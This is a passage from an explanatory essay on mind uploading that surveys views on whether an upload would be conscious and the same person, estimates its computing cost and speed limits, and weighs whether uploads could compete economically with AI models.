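The first two rows do not show that philosophers changed their minds, because the 2020 survey covered a much broader group and its percentages leave out people who skipped the question, whom the 2009 figures include. The comparison between the 2020 rows is more informative. A teletransporter builds another living brain, so almost the only doubt is whether it is the same person. Uploading adds doubt about whether the result is conscious, which could explain most of the extra 14 percentage points for death. But fewer people answered the uploading question (about 1,000, against nearly 1,600), and many of them had volunteered for extra questions. The question also didn't specify whether the replacement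 was gradual or instant, which Chalmers thinks matters a great deal.

Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness in 2020, with 33%. Among respondents, 39% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious and 27% rejected it. AI researchers may be more confident. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 70% of whom expected conscious AI by 2100. These figures are not direct evidence about uploads, which would copy a system already known to be conscious.

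People outside academic philosophy can be much more optimistic. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after destructive uploading as about themselves today. The survey write-up describes this result as baffling, since most people care less about their distant future even without uploading. Respondents to a cryonics survey are not typical of the public, and some who say they care about their uploaded selves might still refuse the procedure.

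### Deciding whether to upload

A person deciding whether to upload needs both answers to be yes, so the doubts multiply:

chance of survival = chance that the upload is conscious × chance that it is the same person, if it is conscious

Someone who thinks an upload has an 80% chance of being conscious, and that a conscious upload has a 60% chance of being the same person, should put their own chance of surviving at 48%, even if the technicians make no mistakes. Those are terrible odds for a healthy thirty-year-old, but they could be very attractive to someone with a week to live, as long as the upload is unlikely to wake up damaged and in distress.

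Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and would happily choose it over staying in a biological body that the world was leaving behind. His preference for gradual uploading makes sense even for people who are unsure about the philosophy, because it does as well as a scan on nearly every theory of identity and better on some. However, it does not answer Seth's or Tononi's objections.

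Nobody knows how to upload a person gradually, so the first people to upload would probably have their brains scanned after death, although the case for surviving that is weaker. People who arrange to have their brains preserved already face a similar choice. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma, and doctors could then upload that person gradually. But the fixatives that best protect synapses for scanning make revival far less likely.

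Humans could enter artificial worlds this way only if uploads are conscious and are the same people as the originals. If uploads are not conscious, a program that talks and works like Dave could live in Moravec's computed universe, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. If they are conscious but are new people, the upload would be Dave's descendant, with a human mind, and Dave himself would not have gone.

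## How fast an upload could run and what it would cost

Published claims about the speed of an upload differ by a factor of about six million. Moravec's figure of one subjective year per second is a speed-up of nearly 32 million times. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects a typical upload to run at about 1,000x and the fastest at around 1,000,000x. The 2026 forum memo on brain emulation puts the limit at about 5x.

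These writers assume different hardware. Moravec supposes "very fast hardware" and gives no calculation. Hanson describes an economy perhaps a century away, where manufacturers design computers specially to run brains. The memo's author assumes AI chips and networks that companies can buy now. Even 5x may be optimistic on that equipment, because no simulation with as many neurons as a human brain has reached 1x yet.

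### How much arithmetic a brain takes

The memo starts from a fairly detailed model. It divides each of the brain's 86 billion neurons into five connected compartments and follows the electric currents through each one. It also follows how each of 170 trillion synapses tires or strengthens over a few seconds of use. The computer recalculates everything 10,000 times per second of experience, or once every 0.1 milliseconds. The cost in FLOP/s, arithmetic operations per second, is:

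- neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 345 operations × 10^4 steps = 3 × 10^17
- synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 8 operations × 10^4 steps = 1.4 × 10^19

Synapses account for 98% of the total computation, and almost all of it is unnecessary. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so a given synapse receives no signal at nearly every time step. Between signals, its state decays along a known curve. The program can therefore skip the synapse until the next signal arrives and then calculate the whole decay at once, which takes about 100 operations. At one signal per second, this reduces the computation for each synapse from 80,000 operations per second to 100.

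The neurons' voltages change constantly, so the program can't skip updating them, and these updates now account for most of the arithmetic. With allowances for learning and overheads, the memo's total is between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives a much lower figure. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. One of his methods is to estimate how many signals pass through synapses each second and multiply by the number of operations allowed for each signal. For example, if 170 trillion synapses each carry one signal per second, and each signal takes six operations, the total is about 10^15 operations per second.

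He also uses the brain's energy budget as a check. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, so if each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more operations than that. He thinks it unlikely (under 10%) that performing the brain's tasks takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith compares his question to asking how many bricks it would take to build a bridge as good as an existing steel one. The brick bridge would do the same job without being a copy. He explicitly leaves out whether the program would be conscious or continue a particular person's identity. His 10^15 is therefore a reasonable estimate for a program that does a person's job, but could be far too low for one that has to be that person. Among the older estimates he reviews, Ray Kurzweil's upper bound for simulating someone's personality was 10^19 calculations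 per second, because he allowed a thousand calculations for each signal. An estimate based on interactions between proteins reached 10^21.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary operations per second. It reaches its much higher advertised speed only on the dense matrix multiplication that AI models need, which is a poor fit for the irregular traffic of a simulated brain.

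| What the computer does | FLOP/s | H100 chips for the arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Performs the brain's tasks (Carlsmith) | 10^15 | 15 |
| Runs the detailed model, skipping idle synapses | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 4,500 to 15,000 |
| Runs the detailed model, updating everything | 1.4 × 10^19 | 210,000 |
| Follows interactions between proteins | 10^21 | 15 million |

### Memory, money and power

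An upload needs even more chips for memory than for arithmetic. The computer has to store each synapse's strength, recent history, and destination in memory fast enough to be read as soon as a signal arrives. The memo allows 16 bytes per synapse for a frozen emulation and about twice that for one that can learn. Storing some numbers less precisely reduces the total to 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes).

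An earlier modeller, Eugene Izhikevich, faced the same memory shortage. Carlsmith recounts that Izhikevich's brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes of memory for its synapses, more than he had, so his program regenerated the wiring at every step. This method works for wiring that follows set rules, but an upload's builders couldn't use it because they need to keep the wiring that such rules wouldn't reproduce.

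An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 38,000 to 63,000 of them. The memo estimates 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central figure of 20,000. Those 20,000 would hold only 1.6 petabytes, so the memo assumes that the builders can delete more than half of the synapses, starting with the weakest. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. It might do little harm to a generic human emulation, but I'd be wary of it when emulating a particular person, since nobody knows what the weak synapses contribute to memory or character. Using chips with more memory is a safer way to reduce the number needed. Nvidia's more recent designs have up to 288 gigabytes, so 10,000 to 17,000 chips could hold the full 3 to 5 petabytes, though each one costs more to rent.

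At the central figure and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the upload costs:

20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 an hour

Running an upload continuously for a year would cost $350 million. If the builders kept every synapse and used H100s, it would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour. The memo projects that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 uploads at the central figure if they did nothing else.

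The chips draw about 700 watts each, or 14 megawatts in total before cooling. A living brain uses 20 watts, so the upload uses 700,000 times as much power. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, though, the electricity costs just $1,400 an hour. Most of the cost is for the chips, and it could fall a lot if manufacturers found a cheaper kind of fast memory.

Memory determines how many chips an upload needs, so running it slowly leaves much of their processing power idle. Speeding it up to 5x on the same machines adds little to the hourly bill and cuts the price of an hour of experience from $40,000 to $8,000. Storing a paused upload's 3.5 petabytes at $20 per terabyte per month costs $70,000 a month, less than two hours of running time. Someone short of money would therefore do better to run fast for part of the week and stay in storage for the rest than to run slowly all the time.

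### What limits the speed

An emulation has to take its steps in order, because each one starts from the result of the last. If a step covers 0.1 milliseconds of the brain's time, then at a speed-up of N the computer must finish it in:

100/N microseconds

The first limit on speed is how fast the chips can do arithmetic. With 20,000 chips, each one simulates 4.3 million neurons. Updating them takes 1.5 billion operations per step, or about 11 microseconds if the chip uses its faster, less precise arithmetic. At 5x speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for the synapses and for messages between chips. At 10x, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short to update even the neurons. This is why the memo sets the limit at 5x.

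A simpler neuron model would raise the maximum speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which the fruit-fly model uses, needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time, the fewest of any common type. The memo's neuron needs 3,450. If the simpler neuron turned out to be good enough, the arithmetic for each step would take a fraction of a microsecond, and communication would become the main limit. A round trip through a data-centre network takes about a microsecond, which is all the time available for a step at 100 times real-time speed.

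Adding chips also increases the speed, up to a point. Running the detailed model at 1,000x would take four million chips, about 200 times as many as at 5x. The chips would draw 2.8 gigawatts and fill a building several hundred metres across. But light travels only 30 metres in one step of the simulation at that speed, so a signal couldn't cross the building in time.

Fortunately, signals in a real brain are late as well. A signal typically takes something like a millisecond to leave one neuron and affect the next, and between distant regions it can take 10 milliseconds or more. The computer therefore doesn't have to deliver it by the next step. It only has to deliver it before the brain would have. If d is the natural delay between two neurons and c is the speed of light, the chips that run them can be at most this far apart:

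maximum distance = c × d / N

| Speed-up | Distance light travels in one step | With a 1-millisecond delay | With a 10-millisecond delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 30 km | 300 km | 3,000 km |
| 1,000x | 30 m | 300 m | 3 km |
| 1,000,000x | 3 cm | 30 cm | 3 m |
| 32,000,000x | 1 mm | 1 cm | 9 cm |

The builders would put neurons with short delays between them on the same chip or on neighbouring ones. Some neurons have direct electrical connections with almost no delay, but these mostly join close neighbours. With a good layout, the brain's natural delays loosen the limit by a factor of 10 to 100, so a speed-up of 1,000x may be barely possible in a large data centre with an excellent network. A million-fold speed-up is not possible, because the entire machine would have to fit into a space a few metres wide, and most of its connections would have to be much shorter than that.

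The speed of light would allow Moravec's 32,000,000x speedup in a computer slightly smaller than a human brain, but heat would be a serious problem. If the computer used energy as efficiently as a brain does, it would release 20 watts × 32 million, or about 640 megawatts, from a space the size of a head. Even at the Landauer limit described earlier, a program doing 3 × 10^17 operations per subjective second, each erasing a thousand bits, would release nearly 30 megawatts. To reach this speed, engineers would have to compute reversibly or find a far simpler program that is still the same person. Moravec's figure doesn't break any law of physics, but his essay gives no reason to think it likely.

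### What brain-like chips could change

Ordinary chips keep memory and processing apart and spend much of their time and energy moving data between them. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's design, store each synapse next to the circuit that uses it and stay idle until a signal arrives. This helps with memory and the connections between chips, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider the two most important bottlenecks for mammal-sized simulations.

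Some of these machines already run faster than biological neurons. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, has 512 electronic neurons per chip and runs at about 1,000 times biological speed. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel says it can run all of its neurons at 20 times biological speed. About 75 Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain, but matching its synapses would take about 1,300, which would draw about 3.5 megawatts. They would use a quarter of the power in the memo's estimate and run four times as fast.

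This comparison favors the brain-like machines, because their neurons are much simpler than the memo's and the calculation assumes that 1,300 machines would run as smoothly as one. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, doubt that such hardware is ready for a human brain, partly because there isn't enough of it and partly because the brain's long-range connections are so uneven. Circuits that copy the brain's layout are also harder to change than software. If researchers discovered that a synapse does something the designers had left out, they could add it to a software emulation overnight, but a chip might need a new production run.

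### The largest simulations so far

Lu and colleagues, who work mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, have run the largest simulation of a human brain by number of neurons. They used 14,012 graphics chips for 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The time it took to simulate one second depended on how often the neurons fired:

| Average firing rate | Computing time for one second | Speed |
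|---|---|---|
| 7 per second | 65 seconds | 1/65 |
| 15 per second | 78.8 seconds | 1/79 |
| 30 per second | 118.8 seconds | 1/119 |

The slowest figure, about 1/120, is often quoted, and it assumes 30 signals per second, far more than most human neurons produce. Extending the three results in a straight line to one signal per second gives about 50 seconds of computing per simulated second. Most of the computing time therefore seems to go on work the machine must do however quiet the brain is.

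To build the simulation, the team scanned the brain of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author, with MRI and divided it into about 24,000 small blocks. They gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, estimated from the scan how likely any two blocks were to be connected, and drew individual synapses at random to match those estimates. Because the synapses were random, the simulation was not an upload of Feng or anyone else. Each neuron in the simulated cortex has about 1,000 inputs, while a real one can have 10,000. The model also has no delays between neurons and no learning, so its connections don't change with experience.

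After the team tuned the synapses to match Feng's brain scans at rest, the model's activity had a correlation of 0.93 with the scans. This is less impressive because the team had tuned the model to those same scans. In a harder test, they fed it signals estimated from one author's brain as he looked at pictures, and used the activity that spread through the model to predict how pleasant he would find each picture. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his ratings over 30 trials. This result concerns broad patterns of blood flow, which very different synapses could also produce.

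An older simulation ran even more slowly. A Japanese team led by Tadashi Yamazaki modelled the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, on the K supercomputer. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, ran at 1/578 of real speed on 82,944 processors. The Fudan simulation had nearly nine times as many synapses and ran roughly five to nine times as fast, depending on the firing rate.

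That progress is encouraging, but the memo's 5x is still more than 300 times faster than the best Fudan result, and it assumes a more complicated neuron, more than three times as many synapses and time steps a tenth as long. Newer chips and networks would close part of the gap, and skipping idle synapses might close more. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an account of the same Fudan platform, no technology then available could run a nearly complete human brain with realistic structure faster than real time. The 5x figure is best read as a ceiling for present hardware, and the first upload on such machines could easily run slower than a living person.

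### Smaller bodies for faster minds

Some uploads would want a physical body as well as a simulated one. Small bodies suit fast minds because they respond sooner, and Hanson would shrink the body in proportion to the speed-up. The reason for that proportion is mechanical. Suppose every part of a body shrinks together, and L is its height. A muscle's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows with L², but the mass it moves grows with L³. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it grows with 1/L. The distance a hand has to travel grows with L, which gives:

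time for a movement = √(2 × distance / acceleration), which is proportional to √(L × L) = L

A body a thousandth of human height can therefore move its hand to its mouth in a thousandth of the time. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would suit a body about 1.7 millimetres tall.

In his 1994 article, Hanson imagined an upload 7 millimetres tall, running at 260x on a molecular computer small enough to fit in its head. He wrote that it would use 16 watts and glow like Tinkerbell. A body that size has about 28 square millimetres of skin, so if it could lose heat only by radiating it, it would settle at around 1,500°C, which is hot enough to glow. He suggested that such people might live under water. With today's chips, the computer would be a data centre, so the upload would have to control its body by radio from nearby.

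Gravity stays the same however small and fast the upload is, so a fall from a height of 1.7 millimetres takes 19 milliseconds, which would feel like 19 seconds at 1,000x. An upload in a body that small would drift more than walk, and a drop of water could trap it. Its muscles would have a millionth of human strength, so it couldn't open a door, though it could assemble tiny machines at a speed that felt natural.

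### What speed cannot buy

Kevin Kelly's objection, that progress soon has to wait for things that thinking does not accelerate, can be put as a formula. If w is the share of a project that consists of such waiting, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / (w + (1 − w)/N)

If waiting takes up a tenth of a project, an upload running at 5x finishes about 3.6 times as fast as a person would. At 1,000x it finishes 9.9 times as fast, and at 1,000,000x, 10 times. The increase from 1,000x to 1,000,000x would be by far the hardest to engineer, but it shortens the project by less than 1%.

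For many projects the share is much larger than a tenth. A drug trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years, however quickly an upload reads the results. A container ship takes about a month to sail from Shanghai to Rotterdam, which is more than 80 subjective years for an upload running at 1,000x. At that speed, waiting a day for a biological colleague's answer would feel like almost three years.

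A clever upload could reduce the waiting by planning better experiments, running many at once, or replacing some with calculations. But calculations take physical time too. If simulating a new material takes a supercomputer a day, an upload running at 1,000 times human speed has to wait nearly three subjective years for the result. It might spend some of that time looking for a faster calculation.

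The upload could also switch to another project whenever one stalled, but each project would still take at least as long as its slowest physical step. High speed helps most in work that depends little on the physical world, such as proving theorems, writing software that runs quickly, or drafting contracts.

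## Whether an unaltered upload could compete with a superintelligence

An unaltered upload has the same mind as the original person, although it may run faster and its owner can copy it. Given equal time, a single upload would by definition lose to a superintelligence at nearly any task, so uploads could compete only through speed, numbers or price. On current estimates, they would be much too expensive. To compete, uploads would probably have to arrive before capable AI does, or find customers who specifically want a human.

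### Moravec's market argument

Everyone in Moravec's computed universe works to pay for memory and computing cycles. Moravec thinks a human would "fare poorly" there, and compares an upload among AIs to a person in a heavy diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

Part of the upload's disadvantage is its simulated body, which an AI can do without. The upload also needs a program to turn data into things it can see and touch. Other programs might appear as animals or demons, data as books or treasure chests, and entries in an account as gold coins. The upload's brain must then turn the coins back into numbers. To check whether a client can pay a bill, an AI reads one number from a record. For the upload to do the same, a program has to draw a page, calculate how it looks from where the upload is standing, and send signals along a simulated optic nerve. A large part of the upload's brain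 then has to work out the number from those signals.

An AI that avoids these costs can charge less for the same work. The upload has to match that price, and if it can't cover its memory and processing time, the upload shrinks or disappears. In a mailing-list message, Leitl (1996) likewise expected competition for computing power to favour streamlined designs over natural ones, which he called baroque and encrusted with barnacles.

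The simulated body is probably the smallest of these burdens. On the earlier estimate, producing an upload's sensations would add at most half a percent to the computation its brain needs. Nearly all the computation goes into simulating the brain itself. The cerebellum, for example, contains most of the brain's neurons and is best known for coordinating movement, though it also contributes to thinking. An unaltered upload has to run all of it even when doing desk work such as accounting.

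Reading and listening also take time. At 5x, an upload that reads 250 words per subjective minute needs 80 minutes of physical time to read a 100,000-word contract, which a current AI model can read within about a minute. The upload could search the contract with ordinary software, as lawyers already do. But then the software does most of the reading, and clients will pay the upload only for judgement the software lacks.

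### What speed leaves unchanged

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind running 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year, and would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. But a superintelligence has better skills than an upload. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, and running the brain faster doesn't increase that number.

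One of Sotala's examples shows how much design can matter. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on a standard production-planning problem improved by a factor of about 43 million. Faster computers accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for 43,000. The old software on a new computer would therefore have been 43 times slower than the new software on an old computer. An unaltered upload is like the old software on a new computer, because its hardware improves while its program stays the same. But this is a single, impressive example, and the human brain may be much closer to the best possible design than planning software was in 1988.

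An AI's designers can use any method that works, and they can give it abilities no human has. Sotala describes a proposal for a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. People see a blue object as blue under yellow or red light. An AI with a codic cortex would similarly recognise two programs as the same when they do the same thing in different ways. An upload would have to compare them line by line, using parts of the brain that evolved for other purposes. It would also keep human biases such as overconfidence. Sotala suggests that an AI might never have these biases, but that now looks too hopeful because models trained on human writing have picked up many of them.

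More time can make up for some lack of ability. A club chess player who had a whole day for each move would play much better, but she would still lose to a phone app that took one second. She might do better to spend the time writing a stronger chess program, but then the program would be winning the games. Very fast uploads would be in a similar position. One of the most valuable things they could do with the extra time is design synthetic AI, which would then compete with them.

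AI models can also work faster than humans. Current models can write a page in seconds, while the best estimate is that a detailed upload on current chips could run at most at about five times human speed.

### What the same chips could do instead

The 2026 forum memo on brain emulation compares the cost of an upload's work with the cost of other ways to do it. At the memo's central figures of 20,000 H100 chips and $40,000 an hour, each hour of an upload's work costs $8,000 to $40,000, depending on how fast the upload runs. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour, so the upload is 40 to 200 times as expensive.

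The comparison with AI is worse for uploads. One running copy of a frontier AI model takes 8 to 16 of the same chips, so the chips for one upload could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. Sotala had expected a gap of this kind because an upload must reproduce everything relevant that a brain does, while an AI can use whatever method needs the least computation.

For a short piece of writing, the memo's author estimates that an upload would cost about a million times as much as an AI. A model writes a 2,000-word document for a few cents, and an upload would take several hours at $40,000 an hour. This is the weakest of the comparisons, because it counts only the words in the finished document. An AI that read sources, wrote drafts and checked them could easily produce a thousand times as much text. The cost ratio would then be closer to a thousand, which roughly agrees with the number of instances.

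The number of instances is uncertain too. A set of 8 to 16 chips usually serves many users at once, so the figure may understate how much work AI could do. But future models may need 100 chips or more per instance, so 20,000 chips would run only about 200 instances. An instance also differs from a worker, since it may be far better than a person at one job and unable to finish another.

Falling chip prices would help uploads compete with living people. If the price of the necessary chips halved every two and a half years, an hour of an upload's work would cost $200 in 13 to 19 years. That is before the late 2040s, when Schons expects the first human emulations. But AI instances use the same chips and would become cheaper at the same rate. Uploads would become cheaper relative to AI instances only if something that uploads need more of, such as fast memory, fell in price faster than the rest.

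Compression could change the ratio much more. Besides deleting weak synapses, the builders might distill the emulation by training a smaller neural network to imitate it. If they reduced it to 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate of the compute needed to perform the brain's tasks, about 15 H100s could do the arithmetic for $30 an hour. The upload would then be cheaper than a skilled worker and use about as many chips as an AI instance.

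But a program could perform the brain's tasks without being a particular person. The memo's author guesses that builders could imitate the next few seconds of someone's behaviour fairly cheaply. He is much less confident that they could do the same for how memories and beliefs develop over years, because they might have to collect training data by running the full emulation for that long. A person would have to live through those years, and each subjective year would cost about $70 million at 5x.

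AI developers can compress their models too. The author also argues that the brain evolved under the limits of chemistry and that much of what it does doesn't matter for abstract thought. A compressed copy would have to keep those inefficiencies to remain faithful. Still, if the cost comparison is badly wrong, compression is the most plausible reason.

### Comparative advantage and the rent

A common reply to this kind of argument is that uploads don't have to be better than AI at anything, because according to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at every task.

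Suppose an AI instance can write ten reports or two songs in an hour, and an upload can write one report or one song. The AI gives up five reports for each song it writes, but the upload gives up only one. Both gain if the upload writes songs and sells them to the AI for three reports each. The upload gets three reports for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI gets a song for three reports instead of five.

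However, the upload also needs chips to run on. The same chips could run 1,250 AI instances, which would write 12,500 reports an hour, so an AI company would be willing to pay almost the value of those reports to rent the chips. The upload can offer only the value of three reports an hour, or 15 if it runs at 5x speed. Comparative advantage means that both sides gain from trade as long as both exist, but it doesn't guarantee that either will earn enough to cover its running costs.

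The next table expresses this in money. It assumes that the chips running the upload could instead run 1,250 AI instances, and that each instance earns as much per hour of work as the upload earns per subjective hour. In the first column, chips are scarce and each instance earns a skilled worker's wage. In the second, manufacturers have built enough chips to bring the rent back down to today's price, and competition has reduced each instance's earnings to the cost of its chips.

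| Per hour of physical time | Chips scarce | Chips plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| One AI instance earns | $200 | $32 |
| Rent on the upload's chips | $250,000 | $40,000 |
| Upload earns at 1x | $200 | $32 |
| Upload earns at 5x | $1,000 | $160 |

The upload falls equally short in both columns. If n is the number of AI instances that fit on its chips and s is its speed-up, it covers the rent only if:

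earnings per subjective hour ≥ (n/s) × earnings of an AI instance per hour

With 1,250 to 2,500 AI instances and an upload running at 1x to 5x speed, the upload has to earn 250 to 2,500 times as much per subjective hour as an AI instance. If the models are so large that only 200 instances fit, an upload running at 5x would still have to earn 40 times as much.

Building more chips doesn't help the upload, because its rent and its earnings fall together. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes a similar process. At first, machines raise human wages by making people more productive in the jobs they still do. Once machines can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

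A living worker could be better off than an upload for a while. If she earned $32 an hour, she could still buy food, and she wouldn't have to outbid AI companies for the use of her own brain. Her problems would start if wages kept falling, or if machines also drove up the price of land and energy. An upload that owned its chips wouldn't pay rent, but for every hour it ran, it would give up the $40,000 or more it could have earned by renting them out.

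All of this assumes that AI can do the upload's job. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that economists and AI companies mostly agree that AI will soon automate some tasks and make many workers more productive. They disagree about whether it will stop there or go on to do essentially all valuable work. If it stops there, uploads could do the scarce human part of each job and might earn far more than an AI instance.

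### Hanson's upload economy

Hanson's 1994 article assumes that computers become as powerful as brains long before anyone can write software that thinks like a person, so human labour remains valuable. In this scenario, companies then learn to scan brains, and uploads become the cheapest way to get that labour.

Hanson considers an uploaded contract lawyer who is deciding whether to copy herself. The copy would borrow money to buy a computer and a body, and repay it from her wages. If the original thinks the copy's life would be worth living after the loan payments, she makes the copy, then considers making another. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so wages fall until she no longer thinks another is worth making. A few lawyers like her would be enough to drive down wages across the profession, and a large share of contract lawyers would end up as copies of one person.

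The same thing happens throughout the economy of *The Age of Em*. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, most uploads in his scenario are copies of the best few hundred humans. Many exist for only a few hours before they end or retire. Wages barely cover the cost of running an upload. All living humans have to retire, but as a group they are rich. The period might last only a year or two, which is 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years for uploads running at the typical 1,000 times human speed.

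Copying the most capable people helps uploads compete, but only while such people are scarce. An uploaded lawyer who charges $2,000 an hour and runs at five times human speed would earn $10,000 in an hour of physical time, a quarter of what it would cost to run her for that hour today. Once thousands of copies of her were looking for clients, she could no longer charge $2,000. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objected that employers would copy the most robot-like people, which would affect how human the workforce remained.

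In a 2006 debate with Hughes, a bioethicist who found the scenario dismal and elitist, Hanson argued that uploads would win in his economy mainly because they would cost much less than living workers, not because they would be more capable. The same reasoning counts against uploads if synthetic AI can do the work for less. Hanson also said that the only way to keep uploads' wages far above the cost of creating them would be to stop the vast majority of them from existing. So even in the economy that suits uploads best, the typical upload earns just enough to keep running, although uploads do well as a group.

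### Teams of copies

Uploads could also compete as organisations. In 2010, the researcher Carl Shulman proposed that copies of one person could form a "superorganism", whose members share aims and make large sacrifices for each other. Sotala explains that an upload may accept being deleted if other copies of it survive. A group of uploads with this attitude would have less trouble with free riders, people who leave the work to others because their own contribution hardly affects the result. The group would also need little supervision, and its members would rarely leave for a better offer.

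Shulman also suggested a way to avoid tiredness. The team saves a copy of a worker who is rested and motivated, runs it until it tires, deletes it, and starts again from the saved version. If a person works 40 hours a week and fresh copies work all 168 hours of the week, the same chips do just over four times as much work. But the costs of $8,000 to $40,000 already assume that the upload works every hour it runs, so Shulman's method would make those figures realistic without lowering them. Each fresh copy also wouldn't know anything its predecessors had learned, so it would have to rely on their notes.

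The copies might not stay loyal. Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly, and he thinks a member of a million-copy family would try especially hard to be different from the rest. Even if the copies stayed loyal, an argument that fooled one would probably fool them all. Hanson also suggests that a lack of variety could be a handicap in creative work.

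A good superorganism might still outperform any human company. But AI developers can already train a model once and run thousands of identical copies, none of which needs rest, so teams of AI instances can have most of the same advantages at a much lower cost.

### Work that has to be human

Moravec allows that a few humans might find a niche making human-flavoured art. The niche could extend to any work that customers value because a human did it, such as performing, teaching or hearing a confession. A better AI wouldn't necessarily take these customers away, because they aren't looking for whoever does the work best.

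But living humans can do this work too, and they don't need 20,000 chips. Unless the customer wants a particular person, a living singer at $200 an hour is much cheaper than an uploaded one at $8,000. An upload of a famous singer who has died would have no living competitor. If she ran at 1x and sold 400 tickets at $100 each for an hour's concert, she would cover her running costs at today's chip prices. If AI companies bid the rent up to $250,000, she would need an audience of 2,500. She would also have to limit the number of copies of herself, because a second copy could give the same concert for less.

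The memo reaches a similar conclusion, that uploads could be worth having only where someone needs a human, or a specific human. It argues that trust probably wouldn't create many such jobs. An upload may have familiar human values, but developers can examine and test an AI much more thoroughly, and nobody knows how an upload would behave after years in such unusual circumstances.

An upload could also live on income from capital. In Hanson's scenario, total wealth grows quickly, so people who own shares or lend money to uploads can become richer without working. Running an upload today would cost $350 million a year, which would require $7 billion in investments at a 5% return. An upload that ran for one week a year and spent the rest in storage would need only about $150 million invested. That might be a good life, and it would not require the upload to compete with anyone, but it would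 depend on the upload keeping its property.

### How much depends on which comes first

According to a review of *The Age of Em* (2016) on the blog Bayesian Investor, one of the book's most uncertain assumptions is that human-level intelligence is hard to understand. This assumption matters because uploads set the price of human-level work only while nothing cheaper can do it. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once someone built human-level AI at a competitive cost.

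In his talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson explained why he expected human-level AI to take so long. He asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had come towards human-level ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly said that AI was probably at least a century away.

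If uploads arrived halfway through the remaining work on AI, they could have a long era before AI caught up. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson estimates that the economy would double ten more times first. If an upload economy doubled every month, that would take ten months, or more than 800 subjective years for uploads running at 1,000 times human speed.

AI progress since then makes this order look unlikely. In 2016 no program could hold an open-ended conversation or write working software from a request in plain English, and by late 2026 AI models were doing both as paid work. That is hard to reconcile with a field that moves 5 to 10% of the way in 20 years without accelerating. The forecasts given earlier also put human-level AI well before the first human emulation. Uploads could still come first if governments banned more capable AI worldwide. The memo's author considers a ban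 the best case for uploads, but his rough guess is that there is about a 1% chance that the world agrees to one and uploads are also useful.

Hanson argues that uploads could do well even alongside capable AI. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a blog post written after the book, he raised his estimate of the chance that the book's scenario would be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. He notes that old technologies often survive where people use them for many different purposes. Cars didn't replace walking, for example. Living brains might lose to computers everywhere because their hardware barely improves, but uploads would run on the same hardware as AI. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expects uploads to keep many jobs for a long time and even win some back from machines. He also argues that brains are better integrated than ordinary software, which is easier to build in separate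 pieces but becomes outdated sooner.

The claim about hardware is the weak point. Uploads and AI may run on the same chips, but on the memo's figures an upload needs more than a thousand times as many. Variety could still protect some jobs for uploads, but in each of those jobs an upload running at 5x would have to be worth at least 250 AI instances per subjective hour. Hanson's prediction leaves time for the price to fall, because it applies only once an upload costs no more than the median human worker. But that condition doesn't account for what AI will cost by then.

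He also rejects the idea that one team will suddenly invent a general AI that is better than everything else. So far he has been right about the single team, since several companies have built similar systems and improved them step by step. But those systems are far more general than the separate tools he expected to accumulate slowly. And even if uploads lost their jobs gradually, to many AI companies, they would still end up unable to pay the rent.

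Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, when he gave a talk called *The Age of EM* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. Much of the scenario's economics may be useful even if uploads never fill the jobs. A commenter on his blog post thought the exact mechanism unlikely but found the economic reasoning helpful for imagining a world with abundant language models. Like uploads, AI instances are workers that companies can copy in seconds, run for an hour and shut down, and competition could push the price of their work down to the cost of the chips.

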